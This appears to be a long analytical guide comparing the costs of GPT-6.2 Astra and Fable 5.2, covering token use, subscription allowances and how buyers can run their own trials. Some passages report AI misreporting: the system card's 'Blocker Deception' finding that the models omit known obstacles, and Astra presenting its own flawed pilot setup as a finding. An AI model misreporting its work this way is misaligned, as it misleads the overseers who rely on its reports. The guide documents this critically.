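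A cost ratio close to 5% does appear on LAB-AA when the models run at different effort settings. Astra at Medium costs 6% as much as Fable at Max and passes slightly more tasks. Sol at Max costs 5% as much as Fable at Max and also passes more. Both figures are accurate, but a buyer could get most of either saving by turning Fable down to Medium. With both models at Medium, Astra costs 26% as much as Fable. That is about a fourfold gap, within the threefold to sixfold range that FrontierCode 2.0 suggested for Agents' Last Exam.

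The cost ratio varies mainly because Fable's cost does. Excluding the runs at Medium and the estimate for the index, Astra cost between $6.35 and $7.98 per task on all three tests. Fable cost between $4.83 and $39.84. It cost least where it finished in three and a half minutes, and most on long legal assignments at Max.

An average ratio would mean little with so few results, and three of the four measured rows from outside testers come from Harvey's legal tasks. It is reasonable to expect Astra to cost 60% to 85% less per task on that kind of work, but Fable may well be cheaper for short research questions.

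## Whether the models use fewer tokens and make allowances last longer

GPT-6.2 Astra seems to use fewer output tokens than GPT-6 Astra on demanding work. The two published reductions are 22% and 34.5%, which are too small to explain a bill that fell by more than two-thirds. Subscribers may also gain less than these figures suggest, because OpenAI counts more than output tokens against a usage allowance. Both figures compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, so neither is evidence about Fable 5.2.

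### The two output-token figures

OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2 with 22% fewer output tokens. GDPval is OpenAI's own test of professional work. For the original version, published in September 2025, experienced people from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their real work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the model's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. If version 2 keeps that method, GPT-6.2 Astra matched or beat the human expert in about six more comparisons per hundred than GPT-6 Astra did.

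OpenAI wrote this test and reported both models' results. Outsiders had no earlier baseline to check the gain against. Eight weeks after GPT-6 Astra's launch, EconoTimes noted that OpenAI had reported no GDPval result for it.

The 34.5% figure comes from Harvey, the legal software company, which ran both models on its own Legal Agent Benchmark. In the statement that Newsroom America quotes, Harvey also reports more than three times as many completed tasks. Harvey knows legal work well, but it is an OpenAI customer, and its statement appeared in OpenAI's announcement. In the two outside tests based on Harvey's tasks, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI found smaller gains over GPT-6 Astra, of 1.7 times and 2.3 times respectively.

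It isn't clear whether Harvey averaged over all attempts or only completed tasks. If the 34.5% reduction is across all attempts, output tokens per completed task fell by more than 78%, since 0.655 ÷ 3 is about 0.22. If Harvey counted only completed tasks, they fell by just 34.5%. The difference matters to a law firm that pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones.

### Why 22% fewer tokens doesn't cut the bill to a third

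OpenAI says that Astra beat GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost on two tests, Agents' Last Exam and Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1.

The second of these is a set of 70 tasks from the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. According to Terminal-Bench-Science, the tasks come from scientists' own workflows, and researchers at Stanford University lead the project. The strongest model in its first results, Claude Opus 5, solved 30% of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's nine-point gain over GPT-6 Astra amounts to about six more of the 70 tasks. Artificial Analysis also ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on this test, which supports OpenAI's claim about the score, but the cost ratio is OpenAI's own figure.

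Three things determine how far the bill falls: the price cuts, the mix of tokens in the old bill, and the change in how many tokens the model uses. Astra's prices for fresh input and output fell by 20% and its price for cached input fell by 60%, so:

New cost ÷ old cost = 0.8 × F × f + 0.4 × C × c + 0.8 × O × o

F, C and O are the shares of the old bill spent on fresh input, cached input and output. Each lowercase letter is the new model's token count in that category divided by the old model's. The formula leaves out cache writes, which would enter it the same way as fresh input because their price also fell by 20%.

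If the whole bill were for output, using 22% fewer tokens at 80% of the old price would cut it to 0.8 × 0.78, or 62%, of the old cost. For the job in the earlier price comparison, with 100,000 fresh, 2 million cached and 30,000 output tokens, the bill would fall from $4.50 to $2.54, which is 56% of the old cost and, like the 62%, well above 33%.

The table shows how much token use would have to fall to reach a third, assuming it falls by the same proportion in every category. "Less than a third" requires a slightly larger fall.

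| Share of the old bill spent on cached input | Reduction in tokens needed |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| A quarter | 52% |
| Half | 44% |
| Three-quarters | 33% |
| All | 17% |

A 22% reduction in every category would be enough only if cached input had made up more than 93% of the old bill. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, that would mean the agent reread nearly 700 tokens for every token it wrote. That ratio is very high even for an agent. Fable 5.2, for comparison, read about 100 tokens for each one it wrote on the Intelligence Index. So Astra probably saved a much larger share of its tokens on these two tests than on GDPval.

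This is quite possible on a long job, because an agent that finishes in fewer steps writes less and also rereads its growing record fewer times. Suppose the job above took 20 steps on GPT-6 Astra and takes 12 on the new model, with the same amount of new text per step. Fresh input and output fall by 40%, but rereading falls by 65%, because it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The new bill is $1.48, or 33% of $4.50, so a 40% reduction in steps, together with the price cuts, would be just enough.

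The effort setting is another possible explanation. On Artificial Analysis's legal test, GPT-6.2 Astra at Max cost 46% as much as GPT-6 Astra at Max. But GPT-6.2 Astra at High cost 28% as much as the older model at Max and still passed more tasks. If OpenAI compared the new model at a moderate setting with the old one at its highest, "less than a third" would be true, and useful to customers who had been running the old model at Max. Customers who already used a lower setting would save less.

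### What outside tests found

The table compares the two Astra models' costs per task. The last column shows the estimated change in token use, assuming that cached input made up half of the old bill. For the finance test, it shows the change Vals AI measured directly.

| Test | Source of the figures | New cost as a share of old | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | OpenAI | Less than 33% | More than 44% fewer |
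| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | OpenAI | Less than 33% | More than 44% fewer |
| HLAB-Vals-1.1 (legal) | Vals AI | 29% | 52% fewer |
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 (legal), both at Max | Artificial Analysis | 46% | 23% fewer |
| Finance Agent v2.1 | Vals AI | 102% | 42% more |

The Vals AI legal result shows that savings as large as OpenAI's occur in outside tests. The Artificial Analysis result is consistent with Harvey's figure. If the old bill was half cached input and half output, then using 34.5% fewer output tokens and the same amount of cached input would make the new bill 46% of the old one, exactly what Artificial Analysis measured. The even split is a guess, so the match is partly luck, but it makes Harvey's figure easier to believe.

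The finance test is a clear exception, and so is Willison's pelican drawing at Max effort, where the new Astra used more tokens than the old one. OpenAI limited its claim to "demanding tasks", but a customer can't always tell in advance which of their tasks OpenAI would call demanding.

More direct evidence comes from programmers' everyday work. *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (micjm, 2026) uses data from micjm's own system, Agent Duel, in which models compete on the same real task and users vote on the results. micjm compared each model's median token use with that of its opponents on the same completed tasks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used roughly as many tokens as their opponents. Both 6.2 models used far fewer, and the drop was clearest in reasoning tokens.

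| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in output tokens | p = 0.022 | p = 0.0055 |
| Drop in reasoning tokens | p = 0.0064 | p = 0.00013 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a drop at least this large by chance if nothing had changed. It is about 1 in 45 for Astra's output tokens, which is decent evidence but the weakest of the four results, and about 1 in 7,700 for Sol's reasoning.

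The comparison with opponents is imperfect because the opponents change too. Fable 5.2, which often uses a great many tokens, was released eight days before the 6.2 models. If the 6.2 models faced it more often than their predecessors did, their token use would look lower by comparison even if it hadn't changed. I expect this explains some of the drop but not all of it, and the drop is in the direction OpenAI claimed.

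Using fewer tokens isn't a fault if the work stays good, though Micjm calls the new models "underthinking outliers". Astra's score on the Intelligence Index rose by five points. Sol's results are more concerning because, according to Artificial Analysis, its answers about code left out key facts, which lowered its score on one test, SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, by 14 points. Shorter reasoning or a habit of writing shorter answers could cause such omissions. Either way, a user who has to ask a second question loses some of the saving.

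Artificial Analysis also compared output tokens across companies. At almost every level of quality on its index, the model that used the fewest output tokens per task came from OpenAI. The only exception was Fable 5.2, the top scorer. OpenAI's models therefore tend to use fewer output tokens than rivals of similar quality, though this was already true of GPT-6 Astra.

### How a model comes to use fewer tokens

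OpenAI has explained little about how it made the 6.2 models more efficient. It said more about GPT-6 Astra, and the new models probably build on the same methods.

| Change | What it mainly saves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning | Output | Micjm's data on both 6.2 models |
| Fewer retries | Output and rereading | OpenAI's statement about training GPT-6 Astra |
| Fewer tool calls | Rereading | A customer's statement about GPT-6 Astra |
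| Condensed records | Rereading | OpenAI's harness for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |

A developer can train a model to reason briefly by rewarding it for doing so. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) rewarded only correct answers, and gave larger rewards to those that were shorter than the model's other correct answers to the same question. The trained models needed much less computation to run and kept most of their accuracy. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) trained a model to keep to a reasoning length stated in the prompt, which works rather like an effort setting. OpenAI may use something similar, but it hasn't said so.

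A more capable model may also need less written reasoning even without such a reward. Android Authority reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said more capable models can do harder tasks with fewer language tokens, and sometimes with none. He gave this as one reason monitoring models is getting harder. Shorter reasoning saves money, but it leaves less for a person to check when an agent makes a mistake.

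**Fewer retries.** In a September post for businesses, OpenAI said it had trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks "in fewer tokens with fewer retries". If an agent repeats a step until it works, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average. Raising p from 60% to 80% cuts the average by 25%, from 1.67 attempts to 1.25. The token saving is larger, because failed attempts stay in the record and the model rereads them at every later step.

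**Fewer tool calls.** The same post quotes Serena Ge, the head of Datacurve, saying that GPT-6 Astra set a record on the company's coding benchmark with fewer steps than earlier frontier models. An agent might save steps by opening three files in one request instead of three, or by testing a change once at the end. Fewer steps would be a good explanation for the large savings on Agents' Last Exam, but OpenAI has not published step counts for the 6.2 models on that test.

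GPT-6 Astra performed better and cost less on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness that kept its hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations. When OpenAI launched that model, it also introduced a new way for Codex to preserve and retrieve earlier material.

Condensing a record costs money at first but can save money later. If Astra replaces a 100,000-token record with a 5,000-token summary, rereading the record once costs 4 cents, writing the summary costs 20 cents, and storing it costs 5 cents, or 29 cents in total. Each later step then rereads 95,000 fewer tokens, which saves 3.8 cents, so the savings exceed the initial cost after eight steps. The summary adds output tokens but can still lower the total cost, which is another reason not to judge a model's cost by output alone.

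### How ChatGPT allowances work

OpenAI also claims that subscribers can get more done within their usage limits. Most users of ChatGPT Work and Codex pay a monthly fee instead of paying per token, so this claim matters more to them than API prices.

The two products share one allowance. OpenAI limits use over five hours, over a week, or both, depending on the plan. A new five-hour window starts with the first message after the previous window ends, and a user with both limits needs allowance left in each. The Pro plans currently have no five-hour limit.

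The allowance isn't a fixed number of tasks. OpenAI's guide for the previous models gives these estimates of how many messages a subscriber to Plus or Standard Business can send from their own computer in five hours:

| Model | Messages per five hours |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5–45 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15–160 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 15–150 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 350–3,000 |

The ranges are wide because one message can ask for anything from a single corrected formula to a whole financial model. The highest estimate for GPT-6 Astra is nine times the lowest, so a user could easily miss a 28% improvement in an ordinary week. Choosing Sol instead of Astra makes a bigger difference, allowing three to three and a half times as many messages.

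A higher effort setting doesn't change the rate at which OpenAI counts each token, but it usually makes the model use more of them. OpenAI suggests that people who get good results from Sol at High try Astra at Low or Medium, since Astra at Low can do better than Sol at High. A task can use allowance even if the model makes a mistake or doesn't finish, so the loops and abandoned tasks that early users complained about would also use subscribers' allowances.

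Faster modes use up the allowance much more quickly. Under OpenAI's October rate card, Fast mode used it at 2.5 times the standard rate, and Ultrafast used it at eight times the standard rate for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. API prices for these modes were two and six times the standard price, so choosing a faster mode increased a subscriber's allowance use proportionally more than an API customer's bill. The allowance multiples for the 6.2 models may be lower, since their introductory Ultrafast price is only three times the standard one. At eight times the standard rate, a subscriber whose tasks each used 22% fewer tokens would finish only 16% as many tasks per allowance as at standard speed on the old model.

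### How much further an allowance goes

If OpenAI counted only output tokens against the allowance, using 22% fewer per task would allow 28% more tasks (1 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 1.28). Harvey's 34.5% reduction would allow 53% more.

OpenAI almost certainly counts input as well. Its guide says that larger inputs use more of the allowance. Subscribers can buy credits when their allowance runs out, and OpenAI charges these for every category of token too. In its add-ins for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, it charges 250 credits per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, 25 for cached input and 1,250 for output, which is exactly 25 credits for each dollar of the API price.

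The table applies three possible ways of counting to the same job of 100,000 fresh input tokens, 2 million cached input tokens and 30,000 output tokens. It assumes that the new model writes 22% fewer tokens and reads the same number.

| What OpenAI counts | Old model | New model | Extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens only | 30,000 | 23,400 | 28% |
| All tokens, at the old model's rates | $4.50 | $4.17 | 8% |
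| All tokens, each model at its own API prices | $4.50 | $2.54 | 77% |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the November price cuts also apply to allowances. They might not, because OpenAI left included usage and the five-hour and weekly limits unchanged when it temporarily cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol for customers who pay by the token. In its launch statement, OpenAI also attributed the extra work to fewer output tokens, not to lower prices or larger limits. A subscriber who does this kind of job could therefore gain as little as 8%, or much more if the new model also takes fewer steps.

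*KI-Abos*, an article by Stegmüller on the German site Hardwareluxx, reports that OpenAI has corrected a mistake in how it counted GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol use. The mistake dated from the models' launch, so measurements from before the correction don't show how far an allowance goes now. Stegmüller also criticises OpenAI for remaining opaque about its limits.

Users' memories of how long their allowances lasted in September are also unreliable. OpenAI gave eligible subscribers one saved reset on 3 September and another on 4 September, which they could use to restore their allowance, and then reset everyone's limits automatically on 7 September. Someone who used all three could have done far more work with GPT-6 Astra that week than the plan normally allows.

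Micjm's data are the best user measurements of the new models so far, but they cover tokens per task, not allowances. Subscribers can get a better idea of how fast they use their allowance from the Codex desktop app, which lists the credits used by each recent chat and, when available, the model, effort setting and speed. Comparing the credits used for similar jobs would be more informative than noticing when an allowance runs out.

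None of this shows whether a ChatGPT plan lasts longer than a Claude plan. Each company decides how much use to include for a given fee, so 10% of one allowance has no fixed equivalent in the other. This is true even though the two systems have looked alike since August 2025, when Anthropic added weekly limits to the five-hour limits on its paid plans. Even if Astra costs a fifth as much as Fable on the API, a Claude subscriber could get more work done per month than a ChatGPT subscriber if Anthropic's plan includes enough extra use.

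## How to compare the two models' costs on your own work

The charge for using a model is often the smaller part of the cost of a piece of work. Someone also has to check the result and fix it, and an uncaught mistake can cost more than everything else combined. A buyer choosing between Astra and Fable 5.2 therefore needs to compare the total cost of getting a usable result from each.

### The full cost of a usable result

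Cost per usable result = (attempts × model cost per attempt + checking time × hourly cost + repair time × hourly cost + cost of undetected errors) ÷ usable results

The model cost is the token bill plus any charges for tools. The hourly cost is what the employer pays per hour for the person who checks and repairs the work. A result is usable if it meets the buyer's standard, with or without repairs. A result that someone accepts but later finds to be wrong doesn't count as usable.

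Suppose a law firm has each model write 100 drafts, at the costs Artificial Analysis measured on legal assignments with both models at Max ($6.35 for Astra and $39.84 for Fable). The other figures are invented. A lawyer's time costs $80 an hour, and checking a draft takes half an hour. Astra's drafts need 30 repairs and Fable's need 25, at an hour each. With either model, three drafts are beyond repair and two others contain an error that costs $500 once discovered, leaving 95 usable. The last column changes only the checking time for Astra, adding an extra hour per draft.

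| Cost of 100 drafts | Astra | Fable | Astra, with an extra hour of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | $635 | $3,984 | $635 |
| Checking | $4,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Repair | $2,400 | $2,000 | $2,400 |
| Undetected errors | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $8,035 | $10,984 | $16,035 |
| Per usable result | $85 | $116 | $169 |

In the first case, Astra costs 16% as much as Fable to run but 73% as much per usable draft. In the second case, Astra costs 46% more than Fable. The two models break even at 22 minutes of extra checking per draft.

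Fable's drafts could just as easily be the ones that take the extra hour. Fable had far more material hallucinations than Astra on those same legal assignments, and a lawyer who knows that will read its drafts more slowly. With the extra hour, each usable Fable draft would cost $200.

Checking adds much less to the cost when a program can do it. If automated tests show in seconds whether a code change works, the model's bill may be most of the cost, and the benchmark ratios are a better guide.

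### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Both models still need a human to check their work, at least at the research organisation Epoch AI. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tested them and four other models on real tasks from its own work. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that rank highest on its index of general capability.

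Epoch had run a similar test in October on the previous generation of models (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got roughly what a new employee would get, including its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

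In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place. Each met 65% of the items on which Epoch would judge an employee. Epoch would still have rejected the output for every task or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier items and missed the harder ones.

Checking takes time because some mistakes are hard to spot. When asked to run a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who read only the write-up would have had little reason to doubt it. Fable 5.1's mistake was easier to spot, since it produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

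Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Checking can take very little effort for a narrow task like this, even while broader tasks still need an expert. The October summaries show that people still had to check the work, but they don't give the model bills or staff hours needed to calculate what it cost.

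### Complaints about Astra and about Fable

Keverenge reports that, besides the loops and abandoned tasks, people with early access to GPT-6.2 complained of summaries that were needlessly hard to understand. In one case, a coding project performed worse after days of attempted improvements. The same people also praised Astra for finding unconventional solutions.

A confusing summary or a badly timed question can add a lot of checking time that the token bill doesn't include. Willison quotes the developer Theo Browne, who asked the model to make a new level for the game Outer Wilds. After two hours, it stopped to ask which of two obscurely named video files an internal reviewer process should write to. Browne had no way of knowing. In September, OpenAI had said that GPT-6 Astra could ask questions in Codex while it kept working on the rest of the job, and make sensible assumptions if nobody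 replied.

Thibault Sottiaux replied for OpenAI that some reviewers had missed the company's last-minute changes. That is a fair point about Browne's example, which comes from a feedback letter written before the release. But Kan and colleagues wrote nine days after launch that they still found OpenAI's newest models "extremely unpleasant to work with", even though Astra came first on their own benchmark. The late changes probably didn't fix everything, and Sottiaux acknowledged that ease of use still needed work.

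A more serious problem for a buyer is a report that leaves out what went wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under "Blocker Deception". According to OpenAI's summary, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. An agent that couldn't open one of the contracts might deliver a risk memo without saying so. The checker then has to verify that the agent did each part of the job, as well as that the memo is right.

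OpenAI compared the new models with its older one, so the comparison is not evidence that Fable is more candid. A buyer should look for omissions from both Astra and Fable.

Fable's best-known drawback is that it is slow. In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O'Shei (2026) notes that it took more than four minutes to produce its first token in Artificial Analysis's tests, and concludes that it suits overnight work better than anything a person is waiting for. If a person's time costs $80 an hour, a four-minute wait costs $5.33, or nothing if they do something else meanwhile. Fable finished sooner than Astra on both of Vals AI's tests, so it isn't always the slower model.

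Fable's errors may also be hard to find. Mollick (2026), who had early access, judged in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model's weaknesses are no longer about "simple errors or hallucinations", which makes them harder to describe. The hallucination rate on legal assignments suggests that this is too generous, at least for long documents at Max. If Mollick is right about other kinds of work, a quick proofread won't catch the errors, and an expert will need to check the output.

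Most of this evidence on both models is anecdotal, and none of it comes with minutes attached. A trial can supply them.

### Running the trial

eWeek advised companies in September to run representative work of their own through both models and measure the cost per successful task. These eight steps are one way to do that.

**1. Choose representative tasks.** List the jobs from the past few months, sort them by type, and draw some at random from each type. People who pick tasks by hand tend to pick memorable ones, which are usually harder than average. If the chosen jobs originally took staff much longer than a typical job, or both models fail nearly all of them, the sample is probably too hard. The choice of tasks can change which model is cheaper. For the previous pair of models, MindStudio spent $198 on GPT-6 Astra and $113 on Fable 5.1 over 12 coding tasks, while Artificial Analysis found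 that Astra cost less than half as much per task as Fable 5.1 on its index. If you use old jobs, the finished version may still be in a folder the agent can open. A suspiciously close match to the original is a sign that the agent found it.

**2. Acceptance standard.** This step is to write down what a usable result must contain before anyone sees an output. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a good example, the Remote Labor Index. Human judges compare the AI's work on a freelance project with a professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The best agent, Fable 5, produced acceptable work on 15.8% of projects. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of 50 tax assignments, counts an attempt as a pass only if it scores at least 95% on the marking scheme. Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra 4.8%, though the same two models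 met 65% of Epoch's items. The tasks differ, but a strict threshold turns a respectable average into a low pass rate.

Graders' standards tend to drift as they get used to the models' work. You can check for this by mixing ten of the first outputs back in at the end and seeing whether they get the same grades. The standard should also require the agent to list anything it couldn't do, and leaving something out should count as a failure.

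**3. Run several effort settings.** A small pilot at three or more settings per model is enough to rule out the wasteful ones and compare the rest at equal score or equal cost. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to overstate a model's score. If a model's five settings were equally good, and each measured score had an independent random error of about 4 points, the best score would be 4.7 points too high on average, almost as much as the lead OpenAI reported. OpenAI's September table lists each model's highest score at any effort, which favours the model tested at more settings.

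Buyers should test the setting they chose in the pilot on fresh tasks, keeping the tools, instructions and time limits the same. If the score drops sharply, the pilot score was partly luck. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that companies can rerun evaluations under different conditions very quickly, and that doing so is better for their marketing. A buyer who prefers one model can also change the conditions in its favour without meaning to.

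**4. Running each task three times** shows how much luck affects the result. Surge AI's pass rates don't correspond to whole numbers of its 50 assignments, so it must have run each assignment several times, probably five. GPT-6 Astra's 4.8% would then be 12 successes in 250 attempts.

A tester should decide the number of runs in advance. If the tester reruns only the failures, a model with a 40% chance of success per attempt appears to pass 78% of tasks within three tries (1 − 0.6³). Unequal numbers of runs in the log are a sign of this problem. The tester should also alternate the two models throughout the trial, because providers change their software. If Astra runs in the first week and Fable in the second, a difference in results could come from the models or from changes between the weeks.

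**5. Log every billed category.** For each attempt, record fresh input, cached input, cache writes, output and tool charges, plus the date, model version and effort setting. Also record the minutes spent on checking and on repair separately, since they may be the largest cost. Set a spending limit per task so that a loop can't run all night. Count any attempt that reaches the limit as a failure, but include its cost in the total.

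Logs often omit part of the spending. Browne noted that Astra uses many subagents (extra copies of a model that take on parts of a job), and a harness may record only the main agent's tokens. Crashed attempts can also be missing from the log. In either case, the log's total will be lower than the provider's invoice, so comparing the two after the first day can reveal missing spending.

**6. Record fallbacks and refusals.** Note which model answered each task, if the provider's records show it, and calculate the results with and without the tasks a fallback model answered. A sudden change in speed, style or price per token within one model's results may also indicate a fallback. How often fallbacks occur depends heavily on the work. eWeek reports that on one of Anthropic's own tests, the fallback model served about 23% of Fable 5.1's responses and about half of its coding responses. That test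 measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material, so ordinary work should trigger far fewer fallbacks.

The same applies to Astra. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI tightened its cybersecurity safeguards for the 6.2 models and said this restricts some legitimate security testing. When a safety check interrupts GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. If the 6.2 models work the same way, an API trial could show more failures than staff would see in Codex.

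**7. Grade without knowing the model.** Remove the models' names, put the outputs in a common format and shuffle them. Leave each summary as the model wrote it, because a confusing one makes the output harder to use. The wording may still reveal which model wrote an output, so ask graders to guess. If they are right much more than half the time, the grading wasn't really blind.

A lawyer who has just checked Astra's memo on a contract already knows the contract, and will check Fable's memo faster. Giving the two versions to different people, or varying which model comes first, helps keep this from skewing the timing. If the second version is always quicker to check, whichever model wrote it, the order is affecting the results.

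**8. Report the cost per usable result, with its uncertainty.** Divide each model's total cost by its number of usable results. Averaging the cost of only the successful attempts would leave out the money spent on failures and understate the cost.

Resampling the tasks measures the uncertainty in the cost ratio. For a trial of 100 tasks, a short program draws 100 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and includes all of both models' runs on each task drawn. It recalculates the two costs and their ratio, and repeats this process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the ratios is the range to report.

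The estimated range for cost per solved task is very wide when a model solves few tasks. On Artificial Analysis's legal test, Fable's 7.2% pass rate over 120 tasks is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 13%, treating each task as a single pass or fail. At $39.84 per attempt, its cost per solved task is therefore between roughly $300 and $1,050. Astra's range is about $28 to $65. These ranges are so far apart that Astra was clearly cheaper per solved task on that test.

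### How many tasks it takes to detect a 5.5-point difference

A difference in quality as small as the one OpenAI reported is much harder to establish. The September announcement lists GPT-6 Astra at 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which matches neither the pass rate nor the score on the public leaderboard, so OpenAI must have used a different set of tasks or a different measure. If it used the same tasks and measure in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 64.5% and Fable 5.2 scored 59.0%. Both would differ from the leaderboard-based estimates, but the nine missing tasks could still add at most 3.0 points to Fable's score if the test had 122 tasks.

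Suppose those are the two models' true pass rates. If each model works on a separate set of tasks, the number of tasks each one needs is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ d²

where p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates and d is the difference between them. The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices: a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. With 0.645, 0.590 and 0.055, the answer is about 1,220 tasks per model.

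Giving both models the same tasks reduces the number, because a task that both pass or both fail doesn't affect the difference. The formula becomes

n = 7.85 × (D − d²) ÷ d²

where D is the share of tasks on which exactly one model succeeds.

| Tasks on which only one model succeeds | Tasks needed to detect 5.5 points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 250 |
| 20% | 510 |
| 30% | 770 |
| 40% | 1,030 |

The pilot gives a rough value for D. Giving partial credit can also reduce the number of tasks needed. If the difference between the models' scores on a task typically varies by 30 points, about 230 tasks are enough.

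Repeat runs can only partly substitute for more tasks. In the 30% row, if two-thirds of the variation comes from chance differences between runs and the rest from real differences between tasks, three runs per task would cut the number of tasks from 770 to about 430 but raise the number of runs per model to nearly 1,300. This is worth doing if suitable tasks are scarce and runs are cheap.

OpenAI's 5.5-point lead would probably hold in a rerun on the same benchmark tasks, but it may not hold on other tasks, even similar ones. If one model passes and the other fails on 30% of tasks, a benchmark of 122 pass-or-fail tasks can reliably detect only a difference of about 13 points or more.

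Most buyers shouldn't try to detect a 5.5-point difference between the models. At the legal test's prices, running 770 tasks once on both models at Max would cost about $35,600. Checking the 1,540 results at half an hour each would take 770 hours, or another $61,600 at $80 an hour. If a failed draft takes an hour to repair, 5.5 fewer failures per hundred would save an average of $4.40 per draft, so a buyer would have to produce about 22,000 drafts to recover the cost of the trial.

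Larger differences take far fewer tasks to detect. At the same disagreement rate, 230 tasks are enough for a 10-point difference and about 50 for a 20-point one. The number of tasks matters just as much when you read other people's results. Reuel and Hardy complained that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra didn't give the number of items in its internal hallucination test, on which the model scored 4.2%. The margin of error on that score would be about 4 points with 100 items and about 1 point with 1,000.

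The difference in the models' bills shows up after far fewer tasks. Suppose the ratio of Fable's bill to Astra's is within a factor of 2.7 of its typical value on about two-thirds of tasks. Fifty tasks would then be enough to estimate the typical ratio to within about a third, easily enough to tell a threefold gap from a twentyfold one. The total bill is less certain because a few very long runs can make up most of it, so the reported range should still come from resampling the totals.

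A trial of 50 to 100 tasks therefore suits most companies. It can measure each model's bill and the checking time fairly well, and it can reveal a large difference in quality. If the pass rates are within about 15 points after 100 tasks, the buyer can treat quality as undecided. The buyer can then choose on the full cost per usable result, provided the range for that cost clearly favours one model.
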